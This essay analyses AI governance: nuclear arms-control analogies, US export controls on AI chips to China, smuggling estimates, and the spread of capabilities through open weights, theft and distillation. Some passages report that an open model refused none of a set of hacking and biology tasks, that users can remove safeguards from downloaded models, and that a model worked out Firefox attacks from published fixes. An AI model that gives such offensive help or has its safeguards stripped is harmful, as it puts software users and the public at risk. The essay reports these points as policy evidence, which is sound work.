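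The two explanations also overlap more than the argument suggests. Inspections reassure each country that its neighbours are not building bombs, which weakens its own motive for building one. Jenkins thinks this mutual benefit explains why the NPT has done so much better than early sceptics expected. By his count, only nine members have carried out secret nuclear work or come under suspicion of it, and all but Iraq and Syria stopped well short of a weapon by choice or persuasion. (He seems to leave out North Korea, which cheated as a member, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.)

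The most plausible explanation is that motives explain most of the gap between the 20 nuclear powers Kennedy warned of and today's nine, while controls slowed a few determined countries. These were the countries that worried everyone else, so slowing them mattered a good deal.

### The weapons nobody built

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law and governance, suspects that people underestimate restraint because history books cover frightening new weapons and broken treaties but barely mention weapons that nobody built. He has collected dozens of technologies that governments delayed or gave up. His list includes most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, along with nuclear-powered aircraft and radioactive "death dust". It also includes a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on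 Hiroshima.

He is probably right about memory, but many items on his list are weak evidence about control. Nuclear aircraft were expensive and dangerous, and it is hard to think of a target that needed Teller's bomb. Abandoning a weapon it has little use for does not show that a government would give up one it badly wants, let alone that it could keep one from a rival.

Maas admits that the motives are hard to separate. He finds that treaties, public pressure or moral objections mattered in a few cases, and he warns against assuming in hindsight that every abandoned technology was hopeless. His list is good evidence that states do not build everything they can, which is also Kemp's point. Maas does not expect restraint to be easy with AI. It was easier in the past where a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing in the meantime, or where a single institution owned it, and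 neither is true of AI.

### Enrichment plants and data centres

The comparison with AI works best for enrichment plants. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out a plan to track chips and "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Both are hard to make, and both involve large sites that use a great deal of power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites an Amazon data-centre campus, designed for 960 megawatts, next to a nuclear power station. Inspectors could find either kind of site, so several proposed AI treaties copy nuclear inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) roughly estimates that the direct cost of such inspections would be no more than about that of the IAEA's.

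Enriched uranium, though, has few civilian buyers, mostly power companies, and governments owned the whole industry in its first decades. Private companies build AI and sell it throughout the economy, so strict limits would cost far more and provoke much more opposition. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of striking back after an attack. They see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful, which makes it harder for rivals to agree that they have enough.

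Model weights can also be copied with almost no work, whereas each kilogram of enriched uranium takes as much work as the last. Even if inspectors guard every data centre perfectly, one leaked file can put a model beyond their control. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling compute, accept that this problem has no direct nuclear parallel. They also point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

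Nuclear inspectors can use a fixed measure because 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is as dangerous in one decade as in the next. Rules for AI usually count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. European law, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that no such number stays meaningful for long, because algorithms keep improving and developers can make a model more capable by giving it more computing power when it answers questions, which the training count misses. Developers could also split a training run into smaller jobs. In theory, the 5.8 × 10²³ operations that trained a model called BLOOM could have passed as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each.

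AI training might also become easier to hide, as enrichment did with the centrifuge. Start-ups have already trained small models on computers spread across continents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if this method can keep up with the frontier, which is still uncertain. The comparable shift in enrichment, from the huge plants at Oak Ridge to much smaller centrifuge plants, took about 20 years.

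## Export controls on AI chips since 2022

Chips are the part of AI that most resembles enriched uranium. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best ones from China, though it has reversed or suspended parts of the policy several times. Four years later, China has far less computing power than the United States, largely because it cannot make enough good chips, but it has also obtained a great many chips that the rules were meant to block.

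### From silicon wafer to AI chip

An AI chip has two main components, as Epoch AI explains. The logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it store data and send it to the die. Nvidia designs the logic die but owns no factory, so TSMC manufactures it. TSMC prints the circuits onto a silicon wafer using ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which can print in one pass what older machines need several passes to produce. Memory makers build HBM by stacking memory dies. A packaging plant then mounts the logic die and the HBM on a silicon base that connects them with thousands of tiny wires. A fault at any stage can ruin the whole chip, so a newcomer has to be good at all of them.

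Sastry and colleagues base the case for controlling compute on four properties: it is detectable, excludable (a seller can withhold it), quantifiable, and made by only a few producers. These properties apply more to a factory's next year of output, or to a huge data centre, than to a single server that has already been sold.

Most of the supply chain lies outside the United States, but American export law still applies to it. The law covers foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, and TSMC cannot make advanced chips without American equipment.

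### Four years of rules

The October 2022 rule set one limit on how much arithmetic a chip could do and another on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both. Nvidia therefore sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but did nearly as much arithmetic as its best chips. In October 2023 the government dropped the connection test and began to judge chips mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a descendant of the supercomputer ratings of the 1990s:

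*TPP* = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

The main limit is a rating of 4,800. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, has a rating of about 16,000 because it performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers. The government also extended the licence requirement to more countries. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the government put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit under the new limit.

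In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It also placed controls on the weights of closed models, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. Industry and allied governments protested, and that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce it.

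The new administration was not consistently more lenient. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, and Nvidia sold none in China in the quarter that ended that July, as Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports. By then the administration had promised to grant licences. In September it extended its restrictions on listed companies to firms they owned, but it suspended the change in November.

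The biggest reversal came in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 and more memory. Since 15 January 2026, officials have reviewed applications for chips of this class case by case instead of presuming refusal. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include enough supply for American buyers, third-party testing in the United States, and safeguards against remote use by others. Nvidia's newer chips did not qualify.

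Earlier controls on shipments did little to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American, because officials think buyers there are especially likely to pass chips on. The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

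"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million in one data centre or a linked group, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 750 H100s, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands. Data centres that already rent out more than this 12 million threshold to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

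As of early December 2026, a Chinese company can apply to buy H200s but has little chance of getting anything better. Anyone who wants to rent a large cluster abroad to a Chinese company needs permission. The government is taking comments until 19 January and may still change the details.

### How large the gap in computing power is

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. In November 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated that it had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

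To reach this figure for Epoch AI, they bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on the roofs. The size and number of these units indicate how much heat a building can shed, and so how much power its computers can use. They then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, which together do as much arithmetic as 81,000 H100s. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Even the top of that range would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. Two other Chinese sites they reviewed might match or slightly exceed Horinger.

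China is not short of buildings. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity there, against 56 in the United States. But by Epoch AI's estimate, which Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites, China had about 15% of the world's AI computing power and the United States about 70%. The first ratio is a little over two to one and the second nearly five to one, which fits a country that can put up data centres faster than it can fill them with good chips. (The gigawatts include ordinary data centres as well as AI ones.)

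Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 show how far it is behind Nvidia:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their combined power, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in trillions of four-bit operations a second | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory speed of that chip, in terabytes a second | 4 | 8 |

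Huawei will therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year, and no more than 6% even at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. The gap in memory speed is smaller, which matters a great deal when a model generates a long answer. If the assumed prices are right, a Huawei chip offers about as much memory speed per dollar as an Nvidia one.

The controls are a large part of why Huawei's AI chips lag behind Nvidia's. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes Huawei's logic dies, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does. Huawei's 2025 chip, the 910C, did about three-quarters as much arithmetic as an Nvidia H100, and many of its logic dies reportedly came from TSMC. The 2026 chip does only about half as much as an H100 and has smaller dies, probably because SMIC's larger ones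 have too many defects.

Memory is even scarcer, and only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made HBM. Half of the 1.5 million will use slower memory, and the rest depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms smuggled in or stockpiled. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year.

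Huawei's software is also years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. But Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will train on domestic chips when they must, at a higher cost, and choose Western ones when they can get them.

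### Smuggled chips, and what stops them

China has several times more computing power than Huawei's output can account for. Much of the difference must be Nvidia chips, some of them bought while the rules allowed it. Estimates of the illegal share vary widely. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

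SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, gives a much higher figure. Its *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 and its share of the server use around 1.3 kilowatts, so this would be roughly a million H100s, or fewer chips if many are newer models that use more power. If the figure is right, smuggling has brought China more computing power than Huawei will produce in 2026.

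Some of the evidence is public. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending. The gap is partly innocent, because China goes by where goods were made and Taiwan by where it shipped them, and the category includes ordinary servers. But the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is the price of an AI server. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade this year. That is strong evidence of large-scale evasion, but their 1.5-gigawatt estimate also rests on private sources that outsiders cannot check, and they give no range for it.

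Prosecutors have broken up some smuggling networks. On 8 December 2025, the same day Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. That is small compared with the trade SemiAnalysis describes, and catching smugglers one at a time is unlikely to stop it.

Pressure on the suppliers seems to work better. In autumn 2026, members of Congress began to investigate Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Megaspeed's deals for Nvidia chips were reportedly worth $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China but maintained that Nvidia had not known. A Republican senator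 has demanded the letters that would show what the Commerce Department had told the company (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

The November rule followed within weeks. Nvidia then reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders, and banks paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). These reports are only a few weeks old, and traders may find other routes. Still, a few worried companies appear to have done more to restrict the trade in a month than customs officers had in years, as one would expect if the supply chain is a chokepoint.

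The controls still have some gaps. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Officials also know little about who uses the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot enforce its existing policies unless it requires cloud companies to identify their customers.

### A lead in compute, or a protected market for Huawei

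Huang argues that the restrictions remove Huawei's strongest competitor from the Chinese market, while licensed sales would preserve American influence there. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Both have money at stake, since Nvidia wants to sell in China and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want Nvidia's chips.

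For now, the market evidence supports Amodei. Huang's argument depends on American chips taking sales from Huawei, but Huawei can already sell everything it makes. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand in China. While that lasts, an Nvidia chip sold to China mostly adds to the country's computing power instead of replacing a Huawei chip.

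Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading AI companies used it, found its faults and asked for improvements. Epoch AI thinks the controls could give Huawei the same advantage by pushing Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips, although this has barely begun. In August 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, but that is hard to reconcile with the production figures.

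A different objection is that compute does not decide who leads. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that controls impose costs and delays, but argues that they can no longer determine the winner when researchers worldwide build on freely available models. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones despite the gap in chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected them to catch up on benchmarks but considered the American advantage in total compute more important. Even after one good training run matches a rival's best model, a country needs millions of chips to use that model across its economy.

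The next two years should help settle this. The stockpiled memory is running out, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times by next year. If Chinese models fall further behind, the controls deserve much of the credit. If they stay as close as they are now, compute matters less for making a leading model than supporters of the controls believe. This test is imperfect because Chinese developers can keep up partly through distillation. The number of users Chinese companies can serve, and at what price, would be a better guide to whether they are short of chips.

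It will be harder to tell whether the controls have sped up China's chip industry. One could compare how fast Chinese firms improve at making equipment the United States restricts with how fast they improve at making things they can still buy freely. Faster progress on restricted equipment would support Huang's view. It would be stronger evidence if Chinese buyers still chose Huawei when they could legally buy as many Nvidia chips as they wanted.

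### How long the chokepoint could last

Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to catch up before 2030. SMIC will probably have no advanced Chinese lithography machines until after then, and Huawei's plan to compensate by stacking logic dies will not reach its AI chips until 2030. With Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei would produce the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese firms could supply, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach about 11%.

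China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should ease. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories supply to Huawei, but will have only 11 times as much in 2028. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028, so the American lead would survive, but it is between half and four-fifths of Nvidia's 2026 output. By the end of the decade, China might therefore have enough chips to do whatever American companies can do today, even without better algorithms. The controls can plausibly maintain a lead into the 2030s, but they cannot keep today's AI capabilities out of China for nearly that long.

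Goodman and colleagues argued that an export limit on supercomputers is pointless if it is below what the other side can make for itself. The limit on each AI chip fails that test, because it is set at a TPP of 4,800 and Huawei's newest chip has a TPP of about 8,000. But Goodman and colleagues were thinking of customers who needed one fast machine. AI developers need tens of thousands of chips, so even a mediocre imported chip is useful to China as long as it cannot make enough of its own.

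American politics could open the chokepoint much sooner than Chinese engineering could. The Commerce Department normally writes the export rules, but its Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributed the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests that the department did not want to be seen as its author. The rule took effect on the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and China threatened countermeasures. China has its own chokepoint in gallium, germanium and antimony. It had stopped sales of these minerals to the United States and then allowed them again.

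The trade truce between the US and China is due for renewal by 10 January 2027, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). The suspension of the 2025 rule on firms owned by listed companies ends the same day, after the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it by two months. The US government is evidently using at least some of its controls to bargain with China, and a generous deal could undo years of restriction. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in a single year would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

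## How AI capabilities spread: open weights, distillation and falling costs

Chip controls affect who can train the next model and how many people can use it, but they do little about a model that already exists. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model unusually good at attacking computer networks. By November anyone could download a Chinese model that was about as good at this.

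That comparison comes from *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government. AISI had Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attack three new simulated networks with stronger security than its earlier ones. The two models performed comparably, and neither finished the hardest test. Three simulations are a small sample, but they suggest that restricting Mythos 5 kept others from getting similar abilities for only about five months.

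Publishing weights is the most visible way for AI capabilities to spread. Thieves can also copy weights, competitors can train their own models on a model's answers, and researchers can publish the methods behind it. Even if a government stopped all of this, falling costs would eventually let others build something equivalent.

### Publishing, stealing and imitating

Companies mostly publish weights for commercial reasons. Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, kept its best model closed in 2024 but reversed that policy after its rival DeepSeek became famous by publishing R1 in early 2025. One of Zhipu's directors said that openness attracts attention first and paying customers later, and that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's hosted service (quoted in Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). The same analysis, written for the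 Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, reports that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and that developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Downloads are a poor measure of use, and *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to find out how people deploy these models before acting. But developers cannot enforce safeguards on downloaded copies. When the nonprofit SaferAI gave Zhipu's GLM-5.2 hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible military uses, the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Users can also remove the safeguards from a model that does refuse such tasks.

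Someone who steals a model's weights gets the same thing as someone who downloads open ones. A model with two trillion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive and would take a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit internet connection. People with authorised access can also leak weights. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Nobody can say how common theft is, since successful thieves have good reason to hide it, but governments take it seriously. Chinese officials have discussed making the theft or leak of AI technology an offence under the national security law, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources.

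Developers can distill a stronger model by collecting its answers and training their own model to give a high probability to each word in them, without breaking into the owner's systems. The answers make good training material because they are cleaner than most text on the internet and can show how to work through a problem step by step. Developers still need chips and a reasonably good model to start from. They also see only the words the stronger model chose, while its owner can see the probability of every alternative, which is much more informative.

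In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models through distillation, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of the same. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much these companies gained, because a company distilling a model looks much like any other heavy user, and so much AI-written text is now online that a model can pick up a rival's habits by accident. A developer can close suspicious accounts, or hide a model's reasoning and show only its conclusions, but to stop distillation completely it would have to withhold the model from paying customers. A company that depends on distillation still has to wait for another developer's model to imitate, so it will find it easier to narrow the gap than to take the lead.

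Ideas are even harder to contain than weights. DeepSeek and other open developers publish papers on their methods, and American export rules exempt published research. The leading American companies keep many of their methods secret, but employees who change jobs can take what they know with them. China apparently has the same worry. According to a headline in The Straits Times, it has extended its travel curbs to leading AI staff at private companies.

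### How far behind open models are

Researchers generally measure the gap by taking an open model's score, finding when a closed model first reached it, and counting the time between the two releases. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

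Epoch AI, using its own index, found that open models trailed the leading models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had found a gap of about three months in October 2025, so the gap has been fairly steady. It used to be wider, and *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models, puts DeepSeek V3 almost ten months behind when it came out in December 2024. The smallest gap the page records is 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

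The size of the gap depends considerably on the test used. SemiAnalysis compared the same DeepSeek V3 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was only about seven months older, and found them almost equal on an average of four benchmarks. Developers can also train on public tests, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The real gap is therefore probably longer than three months.

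The gap is also longer than three months in cybersecurity, the area that matters most to governments at the moment. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) compared models on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills. The best open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates overlap, though they come from different tests.

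All these figures count from a closed model's release, so they exclude any time its developer spent using it privately. They may also understate the public's wait, because someone who can download a model may not be able to run it. The one-terabyte model described above would need the memory of more than 30 top gaming chips. The models that Epoch AI found running on a single gaming chip within a year were smaller ones that had caught up with the largest models. Anyone with a rack of servers can therefore have a given ability roughly three to seven months after its first release, and anyone with a good gaming computer perhaps half a year after that.

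An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power to use them on a threatening scale and the United States, which has that power, already has better models. This argument is reasonable for mass use but weaker for crime, which can be committed without a data centre. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack six versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

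### How fast the cost of training falls

Suppose no company ever published weights again, and nobody stole or distilled a model. Abilities would still spread, because training a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every *a* months and the price of computing halves every *p* months, the cost halves every *h* months, where

1/*h* = 1/*a* + 1/*p*

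A training run that costs *C* today will then come within reach of someone with a budget of *b* after *T* months:

*T* = *h* × log₂(*C* / *b*)

If *a* is 8 and *p* is 28, the cost halves every 6.2 months. It would fall from $100 million to $100,000 in just under ten halvings, or about 62 months. But an eight-month halving now looks slow. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed falls sixfold each year, which means it halves every 4.6 months. With the same assumption about hardware, the cost would reach $100,000 in 40 months.

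| Compute needed halves every | Price of computing halves every | Cost halves every | $100 million becomes $100,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 28 months | 9.3 months | 93 months |
| 8 months | 28 months | 6.2 months | 62 months |
| 8 months | never | 8 months | 80 months |
| 4.6 months | 28 months | 4.0 months | 40 months |
| 4.6 months | never | 4.6 months | 46 months |

Algorithms matter much more than hardware here. Even if computing never got cheaper, the wait at the faster rate would be only six months longer. To slow this process, a government would have to stop ideas from spreading, and export controls are worst at that.

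The calculation probably underestimates how long latecomers would take to catch up. It covers only the final training run and leaves out failed experiments, data and salaries. It also assumes that better algorithms reach everyone, which will be less true if the leading companies keep theirs secret. And nobody knows whether a sixfold yearly fall can continue for long. Even so, at the slowest rate in the table, a fixed-capability control over a $100 million model would last less than eight years against someone with $100,000 and about two and a half years against someone with $10 million.

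It would last that long only if the government also blocked every quicker route. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody has to train it again, and others need to pay only for a download and some hardware. At the rates in *The Price of Progress*, the cost of using a given capability would also fall to a thousandth of its starting level within three to four and a half years.

### Why the leader can stay ahead

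None of this requires the leader to lose its lead, because, as Pilz and colleagues pointed out, cheaper training helps the leader too. The formula above gives a rough size for the gap. If both sides have the same methods and chips, and their budgets stay the same, a follower that spends *k* times less than the leader will trail it by *L* months:

*L* = *h* × log₂(*k*)

If the leader spends $1 billion on a model, the follower spends $10 million, and the cost of reaching a given capability halves about every four months, the follower will match that model about 26 months later.

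For China, this predicts a longer gap than anyone has measured on benchmarks. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. If neither side added chips, a follower with a twentieth of the leader's chips would need about 20 months of algorithmic progress to match the leader's current model, which is close to Liang's two years. Bogaart and colleagues give China a larger share, reporting that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That implies a gap of about 13 months.

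The gap measured by benchmarks is three to seven months. Distillation and shared research probably explain part of the difference from the formula's estimate, because they spare the follower much of the work included in the formula. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of Chinese models. Chip supplies have also been growing on both sides, and a follower that gets more chips every year can match an old model sooner. It is hard to tell how much each of these factors matters. If distillation explains most of the difference, the leading companies could widen the gap by guarding their models more closely.

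Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models closely, suggests in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed companies could also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A company that publishes its weights sees much less of what people do with them. In the newsletter's view, economics will matter more than ability in the long run, since only companies with real revenue can keep paying for bigger models.

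The formula also shows why the same restriction can be worthwhile for lead control but nearly useless for fixed-capability control. At current rates, cutting a rival's compute tenfold keeps it about 13 months further behind for as long as the restriction holds, but the rival still reaches today's abilities about 13 months later than it otherwise would. This fits AISI's results, in which the gap in hacking skills broadly held between July and December 2026 while openly available models kept getting better at hacking.

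*Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in a Risky Business cybersecurity newsletter in June 2026, concluded that arguing over access to Mythos had little point. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. The newsletter was right that the abilities would soon be public. But "moot" goes too far, because five months with the restricted model is long enough for a large software company to find and fix many of its own flaws, although that time is much less useful to a hospital that installs its updates late.

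### Could the United States stop open release?

Cheung and Wang slightly overstate the case when they write that Washington has no legal tool for controlling model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights, and the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply, but the June 2026 order showed that the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company's models by letter. A similar letter could probably stop an American company from publishing weights it has kept private. It would do little about weights that are already public, and American export law generally treats uploading weights to an open site such as Hugging Face as publication.

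Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. After publication, controls have to apply to something else that users need, such as chips, which existing rules already cover. A government could also order cloud companies not to run a particular model, or websites not to host it. Such orders would affect businesses, which are visible and mostly obey the law, much more than a criminal with a few servers. For the same reason, the encryption rules shaped what most people used without stopping anyone who went looking for PGP.

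The First Amendment may also make it harder to restrict model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible advice, given that the government lost the Bernstein case over encryption code because its licensing rules lacked such protections. The protections would presumably mean short deadlines for officials and a right to challenge a refusal in court.

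Weights are harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's source code, which a person wrote to express ideas. Training software sets the weights, and nobody can read two trillion numbers for their ideas. But scientists publish weights so that others can check and build on their work, and a court might protect that exchange without deciding that the numbers themselves are speech. A company that releases a commercial product would have a weaker claim.

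Even a complete ban on open releases by American companies would not cover the models that worry Washington most, because the best open models are Chinese. Cheung and Wang note that by July 2026 the discussion had moved towards banning open models by country of origin or requiring labels that state it. Either measure would affect which models American companies use, but everyone else could still download the same ones. Only the Chinese government has direct power over the companies that make the leading open models.

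### China's controls on its own models

Few companies make the leading open models. Of the 324 open models on the tracking page, only 23 outperformed every earlier open model. The page's account of how the gap recently narrowed mentions only four developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, all of them Chinese. Their models are easy to copy, but so few companies produce new ones that the supply looks like a chokepoint, and the Chinese government has started to take an interest in it.

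The Chinese government has so far had good reasons not to restrict open release. Cheung and Wang explain open release largely as a response to the shortage of chips. Developers around the world improve Chinese models for free, and Chinese chip makers can tune their hardware to models whose weights they can inspect. Chinese banks, ministries and armed forces can run an open model offline, on secret data, with no supplier able to cut them off. Free models also build goodwill in poorer countries, and some Chinese scholars hope those countries will adopt Chinese technical standards too.

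China's attitude to open models changed somewhat in 2026, partly because officials feared Washington might use Mythos against them. In May, at a roundtable convened by China's Supreme People's Court, the legal expert Chen Bing proposed that developers should only have to register basic open models, that frontier models should go through a security review and export controls, and that the most sensitive models should generally stay closed. In July, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including open ones. The limits might apply only to future models, and Reuters' sources did not know whether or when they would take effect.

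That same month Moonshot released Kimi K3 and uploaded its weights a day early. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works for OpenAI, said he was surprised that Beijing still allowed it.

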